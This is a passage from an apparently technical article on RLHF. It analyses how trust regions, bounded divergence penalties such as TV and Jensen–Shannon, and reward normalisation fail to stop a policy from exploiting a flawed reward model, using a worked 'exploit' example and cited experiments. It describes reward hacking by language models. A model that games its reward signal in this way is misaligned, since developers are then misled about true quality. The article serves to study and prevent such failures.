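The reply doesn't make the guarantee useful in this example. A sequence TV of 0.05 and a reward range of 1 already limit the true change to 0.05. The bound proves an improvement only if the surrogate exceeds 4.1, and in that case the surrogate overstates the true gain more than eightyfold. A developer could therefore obtain the proof only when the surrogate was nearly as wrong as the bound allows. With the KL figures, the true change is at most 0.07 and the surrogate has to exceed 8.2. Using ranges instead of largest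 absolute values would halve every figure in the table, but the conclusion would still hold. Under the new bounds, the error grows more slowly with length, and they become informative at small enough divergences, but not at those in the example.

The paper also proposes a training method, *Trust Region Masking*, which computes the KL at every token of each sampled response. If any token exceeds a threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the update. The paper argues that dropping only that token would not be enough, because the two policies still differ there and the error builds up over the whole response.

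The formal guarantee requires the threshold to hold after every prefix the model could reach. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mask removes nothing when this condition holds, and that the bound does not apply when it fails, and even a tiny share of rejected responses can then account for a large error. They therefore treat the acceptance rate as a diagnostic and recommend keeping it above 70%. A second guarantee in the paper does not require the condition, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the surrogate. At 70% acceptance, the surrogate has to exceed 0.3 for this guarantee to be informative about a reward between 0 and 1.

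In experiments on mathematical problems with Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, masking kept training stable where PPO's clipping did not. One run rejected responses with a token KL above 0.05, and another rejected those with an average KL above 0.001. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 failed when used separately but worked when combined. A token KL of 0.05 is 500 times the value used in the table. Over 4,096 tokens, the bounds that need only this threshold come to about 2,600, so the theorem can't explain why the method works. Masking probably works because it discards samples whose extreme probability ratios would dominate the update, an explanation the paper also gives. The method also rejects long responses more often, because they have more chances to exceed the limit.

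The surrogate's error bound also depends on where in the response a change occurs. Mao and colleagues show that token TV at position t enters this bound with a weight proportional to T − t, the number of tokens still to come, because an early change alters every later prefix. Their method, CPPO, sets tighter limits on early tokens and also limits the weighted average of token TV over each prefix. If that average is at most half of the limit on a single token, their error bound halves. The cap on the reward gap gives token TV the same weight at every position, whether 10 or 4,000.

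### Occupancy measures

Many environments let a policy return to the same situation by different routes, which text generation does not. A natural distance there compares how often two policies find themselves in each situation. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted:

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ_t γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t).

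These shares add up to 1. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the return, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it on the same scale as one step's reward, is the average reward under this distribution. The proof for responses then also works for state-action pairs.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, the first version of the paper that became *Correlated Proxies*, state the result for rewards between 0 and 1:

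|difference in normalised return| ≤ Σ over (s, a) of |occupancy under π − occupancy under the safe policy|.

The safe policy serves as the reference policy. The sum on the right omits the factor of one half used in TV, so this cap is twice range × TV.

A comparable bound based on how much the policies' action probabilities differ within each state has an extra factor of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A two-state environment from the paper shows why. The agent earns nothing until it takes a certain action, then earns 1 at every later step. A policy that never takes the action has a return of 0, while one that takes it with probability 0.01 per step has a return of about 0.5. The action probabilities differ by 0.01, but the occupancy measures differ by about 0.5 in TV because the second policy spends about half of its discounted time in the rewarding state.

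Laidlaw and colleagues tested which distance better detects that a policy is exploiting its proxy reward. They split training runs in four environments into segments and counted a segment as reward hacking if its proxy reward was higher than the safe policy's and its true reward was lower. Both columns of the table show how often a randomly chosen hacking segment has a larger KL divergence than a randomly chosen non-hacking segment (0.5 is chance).

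| Environment | Occupancy measure | Actions within each state |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The choice of penalty mattered most for insulin dosing. Even with the best coefficient, penalizing action choices gave a median true reward of −73,400, no better than the safe policy's. Penalizing the occupancy measure of states and actions gave −48,900.

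The two kinds of KL penalty coincide in current RLHF implementations for language models, which fits the fact that the expected token KLs over a response add up to the sequence KL. TV has no such identity. In the example with two coins, the token TVs add up to 0.2, while the sequence TV is 0.11.

### DPPO, a trust region measured in token TV

PPO uses the ratio between the new and rollout probabilities of the sampled token, and stops encouraging a change once this ratio leaves an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2. The average of |ratio − 1| is twice the token TV, so Qi and colleagues describe the rule as a noisy estimate of TV from a single sample. The rule treats rare and common tokens very differently. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the interval, but moves less than 0.01 of probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives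 a ratio of 0.808, inside the interval, but moves 0.19.

The proposed alternative, *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization* (DPPO), drops a token's contribution to the update if the token TV from the rollout policy exceeds a threshold and the update would push the sampled token's probability further from its rollout value. Computing TV over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the software approximates it. The simplest approximation is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Another tracks the 20 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. Neither can exceed the true token TV, because grouping tokens never increases it.

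This rule lets the probability of a rare token rise much further. Suppose a response that exploits the reward model begins with a token of probability 0.001. A PPO variant with an upper limit of 1.28 on the ratio stops pushing the token's probability up once it reaches 0.00128. DPPO with a threshold of 0.2 lets the same batch of samples push it up to 0.201. Qi and colleagues want these larger increases because the tokens that ratio clipping blocked most often in their mathematical training runs included numbers, symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since" that help build a correct solution. Larger increases are probably good when a verifier recognises correct answers, but with a flawed reward model they help the policy reach high-scoring errors sooner.

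The paper first tests stability by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematical problems that the model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy in training. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. The paper then looks for the weakest restriction that would prevent the collapse. Blocking updates that lowered the probability of a sampled token by 0.5 or more in responses with below-average reward was enough, although these made up at most 0.5% of updates. A limit of 0.8 was too loose. Stability in practice thus required a limit on a few extreme updates, and that limit was thousands of times looser than the one that would guarantee a surrogate error below the gain.

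The larger experiments used five set-ups built on Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters, about 13,000 mathematical problems, and tests from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. DPPO learned faster and ended with better scores than GRPO, a common PPO variant that compares each response with others to the same prompt. GRPO collapsed in one set-up, and CISPO, a method that keeps the updates from all tokens, collapsed in another. A mathematical verifier has a small, known reward range, so these experiments provide little evidence about unbounded rewards.

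Two further experiments used the scores of a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, as the reward. DPPO again raised the score faster and further than GRPO for both Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers also trained the Qwen model on another set of prompts and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. At step 150, the average reward-model score was 51.32 with DPPO and 36.70 with GRPO. The table shows the benchmark results at that step.

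| | Win rate adjusted for length (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.39 | 69.38 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.05 | 72.20 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.90 | 79.93 | 2,003 |

Up to step 150, the higher proxy score went with better answers, as far as AlpacaEval measures them. By step 450 the score had risen to 70.27 with DPPO and 45.24 with GRPO, but the researchers report that later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which they interpret as reward hacking. This is direct evidence that a trust region in token TV does not prevent over-optimisation. The results in the table are also somewhat flattering, because the researchers used AlpacaEval itself to decide where to stop.

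DPPO's threshold is not a hard constraint either. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, point out that the mask switches off a token's update beyond the boundary but does not bring the policy back. All tokens share the same network, so updates for other tokens can move the policy even further out. Their replacement, DRPO, gradually weakens an update as the sampled token's probability approaches the boundary, and reverses the update once the probability is past it. They report more stable and efficient training.

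TV may not be the best divergence for this purpose. Cai and colleagues extend the trust-region bound to other f-divergences by converting each into TV, so their bounds are never tighter than the original. In their mathematics and coding experiments, however, smoother divergences generally did better than TV, and a KL-based version did best. It improved the average score over PPO-style clipping by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding, although part of that gain came from a better way of estimating the divergence.

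### Small steps away from the reference policy

All of these trust regions measure distance from the rollout policy. This is the right starting point for training stability, because the rollout policy produced the samples that the surrogate reweights. Qi and colleagues found that it even matters which software computes the rollout policy's probabilities, since the software that generates text and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. When they measured DPPO's trust region from probabilities recomputed by the training software, a previously stable run collapsed.

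The developer replaces the rollout policy after each round of updates, so each round's trust region is centered on the latest model. By the triangle inequality, the TV between the final policy and the reference policy is at most the sum of the TVs of the individual rounds. The only other limit is TV's maximum of 1.

In the three-response example with bounded scores, suppose each round allows a sequence TV of up to 0.05 from the current rollout policy, which is far stricter than any of the thresholds above. The optimiser moves 0.05 of probability to "exploit" each round, first from "ordinary" and then from "good".

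| Rounds | Probability of "exploit" | TV from the reference policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.5405 | 0.5395 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0.5655 | 0.5145 |
| 5 | 0.251 | 0.25 | 0.6655 | 0.4145 |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.7905 | 0.2895 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |

Every round stays within its limit and raises the proxy reward. A TRPO-style trust-region guarantee would hold here, because it concerns the reward that training maximises. A tighter guarantee would make the optimiser more reliable at raising the proxy, including where the proxy is wrong.

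A developer could try to control the total by shrinking each step. To keep the TV from the reference policy below 0.05 over 450 rounds, the developer could limit each round to a sequence TV of about 0.0001, which is an average token TV of about 0.00000003 over 4,096 tokens. It is much more practical to measure drift from the reference policy directly and to limit it with a separate constraint or penalty. This also lets the policy take larger steps and undo earlier ones, because only its current distance from the reference counts.

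## What happens when the penalty for drifting has a maximum?

A hard limit on TV caps how much probability can move, whatever the scores are. Most developers instead subtract a penalty, β × D(π ‖ π0), from the average proxy score. This allows any amount of drift, and training favors drift whenever it raises the average score by more than it raises the penalty. If D has a maximum, so does the penalty, and a high enough score will exceed it.

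### Which divergences have a maximum?

As the first section showed, an f-divergence is at most f(0) + s, where s is the slope that f approaches at large density ratios t. Here f(0) is the penalty for dropping a response completely, and s is the penalty, per unit of probability, for giving a response that the reference policy almost never gave. The divergence is bounded only if both are finite.

| Divergence | f(0) | s | Maximum |
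|---|---|---|---|
| TV | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log 2 | ½ log 2 | log 2, about 0.69 |
| KL(π ‖ π0) | 0 | infinite | none |
| KL(π0 ‖ π), "forward KL" | infinite | 0 | none |
| Chi-squared | 1 | infinite | none |

A bounded divergence also obeys a sharper inequality:

D_f(π ‖ π0) ≤ (f(0) + s) × TV(π, π0).

The bound follows from convexity and f(1) = 0, which imply that f(t) is at most (1 − t) × f(0) for t below 1 and at most (t − 1) × s for t above 1. The average of 1 − t over the responses that lost probability equals TV, as does the average of t − 1 over those that gained it. *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) shows that no smaller multiple of TV works for all pairs of distributions. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) points out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV and have an arbitrarily high KL,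 so no multiple of TV works for KL.

A Jensen–Shannon penalty with coefficient β is therefore at most as large as a TV penalty with coefficient 0.69β. A squared Hellinger penalty is at most as large as a TV penalty with the same β.

### The ceiling on the cost

Let μ be the reference policy's average proxy score and y* any response. A policy that always gives y* has a penalised objective of at least

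r̂(y*) − β × (maximum of D).

The reference policy has no drift, so its objective is μ. If r̂(y*) exceeds μ by more than β times the maximum, always giving y* has a higher objective. Because divergences are convex, moving a fraction m of the way to that policy adds at most m times the full penalty, while expected reward rises by exactly m times the full gain. Every partial step therefore also improves on the reference policy when the full move does.

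The table gives D for a policy that always answers with y*.

| Reference probability of y* | TV | Squared Hellinger | Jensen–Shannon | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.684 | 0.526 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.689 | 6.9 | 999 |
| One in a billion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 20.7 | one billion |

The same argument limits how far the best policy's average score can fall below the top score h. After the penalty is subtracted, the best policy scores at least as well as always giving the top response, so its average score is at least h − β × (maximum of D). Suppose β is 1, D is TV, h is 1,000 and no other response scores above 0.9. The best policy must then give the top response at least 99.9% of the time.

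If the scores have no upper limit, neither does the penalised objective, and no finite β is safe. This failure is more general than the one Kwa and colleagues proved for KL, which requires heavy-tailed scores. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under π0, so the tails are light. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 5 raises the average score by 1/β = 0.2. Under a TV penalty with the same β, there is no best policy, because a higher-scoring response always exists and the penalty for moving to it never exceeds 5. If the distribution is cut off at 10 standard deviations, a best policy exists, but it isn't a good one because it abandons every response that scores less than 5, which is practically all of them.

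A divergence can fail in this way even if it has no maximum. Forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that π0 gives falls to zero. But a policy that gives y* half the time and otherwise answers like π0 has a forward KL of at most log 2, however rare y* was under π0. Its gain is half of r̂(y*) − μ, which is unbounded if the scores are. So when scores are unbounded, any penalty with a finite s fails. KL and chi-squared have an infinite s, but that isn't sufficient for protection, because KL can still fail.

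### The best policy under a TV penalty

Moving a little probability from response y to the top-scoring response raises the average score by h − r̂(y) per unit moved, and adds one unit of TV, which costs β. The move pays if r̂(y) is more than β below the top score. Neither the gain nor the cost per unit changes as more probability moves, so if moving some of a response's probability pays, moving all of it does. The best policy therefore

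- takes all probability away from every response that scores less than h − β;
- leaves every other response below the top at its reference probability;
- gives everything it took to the top-scoring response.

To check that nothing beats this, raise every score below h − β to h − β and call the result g. The range of g is at most β and g is never below r̂. By the bound on reward gaps, for any policy π,

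E_π[r̂] ≤ E_π[g] ≤ E_π0[g] + β × TV(π, π0).

Subtracting the penalty shows that no policy's objective exceeds E_π0[g], and the policy described above attains it.

Tang, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, prove the corresponding result for an imagined adversary that shifts the environment's transition probabilities to lower an agent's expected return. The adversary incurs a penalty of λ per unit of TV. The lowest value it can reach, counting the penalty, is the average under the original probabilities with every value capped at (minimum + λ). They contrast this closed form with the version that has a hard limit on TV, which requires a search over an extra variable.

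If β is at least the range of the reward, no response scores more than β below the top one, so the policy doesn't move. In the three-response example with raw scores (h = 50), "ordinary" is 49.5 below the top and "good" is 49.1 below.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 49.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 49.1 to 49.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Above 49.5 | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5395 |

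At β = 1 everything moves to "exploit". The average proxy score rises by 49.4 and the penalty takes back 0.999 of that.

No value of β makes a policy with a TV of 0.05 the single best one. At β = 49.5, every policy that moves between 0 and 0.899 of probability from "ordinary" to "exploit" is equally good. Below that value, the best policy moves the full 0.899, and above it, the best policy moves nothing. A developer who replaces a hard limit of 0.05 with a TV penalty therefore can't rely on tuning β to get a drift of about 0.05.

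The coefficient also can't allow the improvement the developers want while preventing the exploit. "Good" outscores "ordinary" by only 0.4, so a β large enough to stop the move to "exploit" is far too large to allow any move to "good". With a smaller β, probability moves to "exploit", because any probability that moves goes to the top-scoring response. The penalty works well when the top-scoring response is actually the best one. If the developers retrain the reward model so that "exploit" scores 0.2, "good" becomes the top-scoring response. Any β below 0.4 then moves all probability to "good", for a true reward of 0.9, and a β between 0.4 and 0.7 moves only the 0.001 that "exploit" held.

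These results assume complete optimisation. A real training run can only reinforce responses that it samples, so it might never find an exploit with a reference probability of one in a billion. The run would then avoid the exploit by luck, not because of the penalty, and this no longer holds if the policy can reach the exploit through intermediate responses that also score well.

### Why rarity costs nothing under TV

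For a differentiable f, the best policy satisfies a simple condition. Shifting a little probability between two responses must not help, so the score minus the marginal cost is the same for every response that keeps some probability:

r̂(y) − β × f′(t(y)) = k.

The derivative f′(t) is the rate at which the penalty grows as probability is added to a response that already has t times its reference probability. The table compares this rate at the density ratios "exploit" would have if its probability were about 0.05 and its reference probability were one in a thousand or one in a billion.

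| Divergence | f′(t) | t = 51 | t = 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | 100 | 100 million |
| KL | log t + 1 | 4.9 | 18.7 |
| TV | ½ for t above 1, −½ below | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log(2t / (t + 1)) | 0.337 | 0.347 |

TV's penalty per unit of added probability is constant, so rarity made no difference to it in the earlier comparison of distances. Jensen–Shannon's penalty per unit rises at first and then levels off at ½ log 2.

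*SAGE* (2026), a paper on long-horizon reasoning, proves a theorem that shows how differently KL treats rare responses. Suppose that every response earns 0 except for a rewarded set with total reference probability p, where the reward is at most R_max. The best policy under a KL penalty then satisfies

TV(π, π0) ≤ (e^(R_max/β) − 1) × p.

With R_max = 50, β = 5 and p equal to one in a billion, the right-hand side is about 0.00002. Under a TV penalty with the same β, all the probability moves to the top of the rewarded set. *SAGE* treats the KL result as a drawback, because a reward for rare successful reasoning then does little to change the policy. The same property protects against a rare exploit, since a penalty affects both in the same way if both are rare responses with high scores.

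### The best policy under Jensen–Shannon and KL penalties

Solving the condition above for t gives the best policy. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, state the general solution, which applies the inverse of f′ to (r̂(y) − k)/β. For KL, the result is the familiar exponential reweighting, in which π(y) is proportional to π0(y) × e^(r̂(y)/β). For Jensen–Shannon, with the ½ in its definition, it simplifies to

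t(y) = 1 / (e^(2(c − r̂(y))/β) − 1),

where the constant c lies just above the top score and makes the probabilities sum to 1. (Squared Hellinger gives t(y) = (β / (2(c − r̂(y))))², with a different c.)

Far below the top score, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the Jensen–Shannon solution is close to KL's exponential. Close to the top, the denominator approaches zero and the density ratio can become arbitrarily large. No response loses all its probability, as one can under TV, but in the example with h = 50 and β = 1, "ordinary" keeps a probability of only about 10^−43. KL leaves it about 10^−19, which is also negligible in practice.

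For a fair comparison, the two penalties should be about equal for small changes to the policy. When the policy is close to π0, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so a Jensen–Shannon coefficient of 4β gives about the same penalty as a KL coefficient of β.

| Coefficient, KL | Coefficient, Jensen–Shannon | "Exploit" under KL | "Exploit" under Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
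| 5 | 20 | 0.952 | 0.993 |
| 12.5 | 50 | 0.050 | 0.840 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.007 | 0.411 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Both penalties fail to suppress "exploit" in the top row, and both succeed in the bottom row. In the rows between, the probability of "exploit" is a few percent or less under KL but large under Jensen–Shannon. The gap widens if the reference probability of "exploit" is lower. At one in a billion, the top-row probability falls from 0.952 to about 0.00002 under KL but stays at 0.993 under Jensen–Shannon.

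The Jensen–Shannon solution is also more sensitive than the KL solution to errors in the scores of responses that have already gained probability. If one response's score rises slightly while the constant c stays fixed, the logarithm of its probability rises at a rate of 1/β under KL, whatever t is, and (2/β) × (1 + t) under Jensen–Shannon. With matched coefficients, the rates agree at t = 1, but at t = 51 the Jensen–Shannon rate is 26 times KL's. Under chi-squared, the rate instead falls in proportion to 1/t.

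This sensitivity also matters in theory. Wu and colleagues study training in which the model collects new comparisons as it learns, and prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T for a wide class of f-divergences. Their bound contains a constant that depends on f, which is 1 for KL and less than 1 for a mixture of KL and chi-squared. They don't give its value for Jensen–Shannon, but by their formula it is 1 plus the largest density ratio that any best policy reaches, which is large exactly when a rare response gets a high score. They also assume true rewards between 0 and 1, and measure the shortfall in the penalised objective, so a small shortfall does not show that the penalty was strong enough.

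### Why TV does not fit f-DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. If π is the best policy for some reward under a KL penalty, that reward must equal β log(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels because only differences in reward matter. Training then adjusts the policy so that these implied rewards predict the labellers' choices.

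In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extend the method to other divergences and call the result f-DPO. The implied reward becomes β f′(π(y)/π0(y)) plus a constant. Their theorem requires π0 to give every response some probability, and it puts two conditions on f. The derivative f′ must be invertible, so that each density ratio corresponds to one reward. It must also be undefined at zero, which ensures that the best policy never drops a response completely. If a response's probability could fall to zero, its density ratio would no longer show how low its reward was, and the formula would contain an unknown term that differs between responses.

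TV fails because its f′ takes only two values, ½ and −½. The difference in implied reward between two responses could then only be −β, 0 or β. A small change in the policy would usually leave the loss unchanged, so the gradient would usually be zero. The best policies under a TV penalty also lose information about the rewards. In the example at β = 1, "ordinary" and "good" both end with a density ratio of 0, so you can't tell from the policy which scored higher. Chi-squared has an invertible f′, but that derivative is finite at zero, so it fails the other condition. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* fixes this by adding KL to chi-squared.

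The Jensen–Shannon divergence meets both conditions, but its bounded penalty has a side effect. Wang and colleagues leave the factor of ½ out of the divergence, so their implied reward is β log(2t/(1 + t)). Making a preferred response more likely can raise its implied reward by at most β log 2, which is 0.069 at the β of 0.1 they use in one experiment. Fitting a 60% preference requires a difference of about 0.4 between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If both responses start at their reference probabilities, most of that difference has to come from reducing the rejected response's probability to below a fiftieth of its reference value. Under KL, raising the preferred response's probability could produce the same difference on its own.

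### What experiments with bounded divergences found

Wang and colleagues compared f-DPO with PPO on film reviews, using GPT-2-large and a sentiment classifier as the reward. f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence. PPO was unstable when they subtracted a Jensen–Shannon or forward KL penalty from each sample's reward, and it did better when they put the divergence in the loss as a separate term. They attribute the instability to these penalties having a much larger range than KL's. Their formula for the unstable version averages f(t) over samples from the new policy instead of the reference policy. For Jensen–Shannon, this average has no maximum, unlike the divergence itself. It is nearly 700 for a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.001.

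They then trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with f-DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They measured how accurately each model reflected the labelled preferences and used 25 samples per prompt to measure how varied its responses were.

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
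| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Jensen–Shannon gave almost the same results as KL, with slightly more variety and slightly lower accuracy. Forward KL gave the most variety but lost 13 points of accuracy. The paper left total variation to future work.

Go and colleagues used bounded divergences for a different purpose, to measure how far a policy is from a fixed target distribution. Their method, f-DPG, trains the policy to approximate that target. When the preferences come as reward scores, the target is the KL solution, so the KL penalty determines how far an exploit's probability can rise, and the bounded divergence affects only how the policy falls short of the target. The method needs the slope of f but never its inverse, so it can use TV. Across thirteen tasks, such as reducing gender bias and writing code that compiles, no divergence was best on every task. Jensen–Shannon often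 struck a good balance between matching the target and keeping outputs varied. The differences between divergences persisted in models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Later work has mostly taken the target-matching approach. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) matches the policy to the KL solution using offline comparisons. Its framework covers Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger, but its strongest results came from a different family, the α-divergences, with a length-adjusted win rate of up to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2 for a model based on Llama 3 8B. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compared variants of f-DPO and f-PO on dialogue with Pythia 2.8B. These variants improved either variety or win rate, as judged by GPT-4, but worsened the other, while the paper's own method improved both over DPO. Kim and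 colleagues also object that f-DPO does not preserve DPO's optimal policy, but f-DPO isn't meant to preserve it, since a different penalty has a different best policy.

Wu and colleagues ran experiments on small simulated problems with ten possible actions. They compared two unbounded divergences, plain KL and a mixture of KL and chi-squared. The mixture came closer to its best policy than plain KL did.

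None of these results tests the effect of the penalty's maximum. f-DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and never searches for responses with extreme scores. In the film-review experiment, the classifier was both the training signal and the true reward, so there was no proxy error to exploit. An experiment to show the failure would need a long reinforcement learning run against an unbounded reward model, with a TV or Jensen–Shannon penalty and a separate measure of quality.

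## Does normalising reward-model scores add protection?

A TV penalty prevents a move to the top-scoring response only if β is at least the difference between that response's score and the others'. An obvious remedy is to shrink the scores. To *normalise* a score is to replace r̂ with

(r̂ − m) / s,

where m can be any number and s any positive number. This is routine. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations for RLHF standardise the scores in this way before training on them. The usual reason is stable training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) explains that subtracting a constant leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but alters the variance of the gradients.

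### Why the bound does not improve

Subtracting m changes neither the reward gap nor the range, and dividing by s divides both by s. The TV bound then reads

|reward gap| / s ≤ (range / s) × TV,

which is the original inequality with both sides divided by s. The cap is smaller, but so is every difference in score that it could be compared with. If 0.05 of probability moves from "ordinary" to "exploit", the raw proxy gains 2.475 against a cap of 2.475. After dividing all scores by 50, it gains 0.0495 against a cap of 0.0495. True reward falls by 0.025 either way.

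Under a hard constraint, the best policy is also unchanged, because multiplying every policy's expected reward by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. The exception is when each prompt has its own s and the developer limits only the average TV over prompts. The optimiser will then use more of the limit on prompts with a small s.

Normalising can't rescue the improvement certificate either, because the worthless "exploit" still gets the top score.

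With a penalty, rescaling does have an effect:

E_π[r̂] / s − β × D = (1/s) × (E_π[r̂] − s × β × D).

The factor 1/s in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so dividing the scores by s is the same as multiplying β by s, for any divergence D. For example, *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) uses KL coefficients of up to 500, far above those usual in RLHF, because its reward is a negative mean squared error with a large magnitude.

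Dividing the raw scores in the three-response example by 50 gives 0.01 for "ordinary", 0.018 for "good" and 1 for "exploit". At β = 1, a TV penalty blocks the exploit, because moving probability from "ordinary" to "exploit" adds 0.99 to the expected score per unit moved but incurs a penalty of 1. This setting is equivalent to β = 50 on the raw scores, so the earlier dilemma remains. The penalty also blocks the move from "ordinary" to "good", which adds only 0.008 per unit, and the optimal policy switches to "exploit" once β falls below 0.99.

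A KL penalty has the same problem. At β = 1, the probability of "good" rises only from 0.1 to 0.1006, while that of "exploit" rises from 0.001 to 0.0027, so expected true reward falls slightly. Doubling the odds of "good" against "ordinary" would require a β of about 0.0115, at which almost every response is "exploit".

### Constants estimated from samples

In practice, developers estimate m and s from data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) normalised the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference policy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early RLHF paper from OpenAI. They did this to keep its scale consistent across training, which in some runs included retraining the reward model 19 times. This is a good reason to normalise, since the same β would otherwise have a different effect after each retraining. *Don't throw away your value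 model!* (2023) describes the same procedure, with both constants fixed before PPO begins.

A standard deviation of 1 doesn't limit the range, though. The raw scores have a standard deviation of 1.57 under the reference policy, which gives "exploit" a standardised score of 31.5. If the developer estimates the constants from 200 samples and "exploit" is not among them, as is likely, the estimated standard deviation is about 0.12 and the standardised score of "exploit" is about 412. Dividing by 0.12 makes every score about eight times larger, so the penalty becomes about eight times weaker relative to the scores.

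The estimate also depends on whether the developer pools scores across prompts. The two prompts in the first section have scores from 0 to 2 and from 100 to 102. Their pooled standard deviation is about 50, so dividing by it leaves a range of 0.04 on each prompt. Subtracting each prompt's mean first avoids this. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that earlier work shifted the scores to average 0 on every prompt.

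*Min–max scaling* subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest. The 2025 version of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that normalisation bounds all reward-model values between 0 and 1. That is true only for scores within the limits used for scaling. If the developer fits those limits on reference samples that don't include "exploit", the limits are 0.5 and 0.9. A raw score of 50 for "exploit" then becomes 123.75, and even a raw score of 1 becomes 1.25.

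### Constants that change during training

Some software updates the constants as the policy changes. If it tracks a running minimum and maximum, the first sample of "exploit" raises the maximum from 0.9 to 50. From then on, "exploit" scores 1, "good" drops from 1 to 0.008, and any given β has the same effect as a β about 124 times larger had before. The observed scores stay between 0 and 1, but the policy can no longer learn much from the difference between "good" and "ordinary".

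The table shows the standard deviation of the raw scores, calculated from the current policy's responses, at four stages of a takeover by "exploit". Normalising multiplies β by this standard deviation. A running standard deviation reacts less to the takeover.

| Probability of "exploit" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 24.7 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 |

The penalty becomes stronger at first, then weakens as the responses become uniform. It is never strong enough to stop the takeover if D is TV and β is 1. A standard deviation is at most half the range, so the standardised scores on a single prompt have a range of at least 2, whatever the scale of the raw scores. Moving probability from the lowest-scoring response to the highest-scoring one therefore raises the expected standardised score by at least 2 per unit of probability moved, and raises the penalty by at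 most β.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that running min–max scaling reduced exploitation of the reward model, while running standardisation did not. The difference between the two scalings may help explain this result.

The order of normalising and subtracting the penalty also matters. *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the KL penalty from the score, then standardises over the whole batch. This divides the score and the penalty by the same factor, so β has the same effect as it would on raw scores. A batch typically holds 1,024 or more samples, and according to the paper, the mean and standard deviation settle to stable constants.

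The normalising constants can also differ between prompts. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trains image generators, tracks a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt separately. If the penalty stays outside the normalisation, each prompt has its own effective β, and the penalty is weakest on prompts where most responses get nearly the same score.

Without a penalty, multiplying all scores by a constant should make little difference. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor nearly cancels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that PPO's training curves looked alike with and without reward scaling.

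### Group standardisation in GRPO

GRPO standardises scores within each group of G responses to the same prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the formula for the weight of response i in the update:

A_i = (r̂_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

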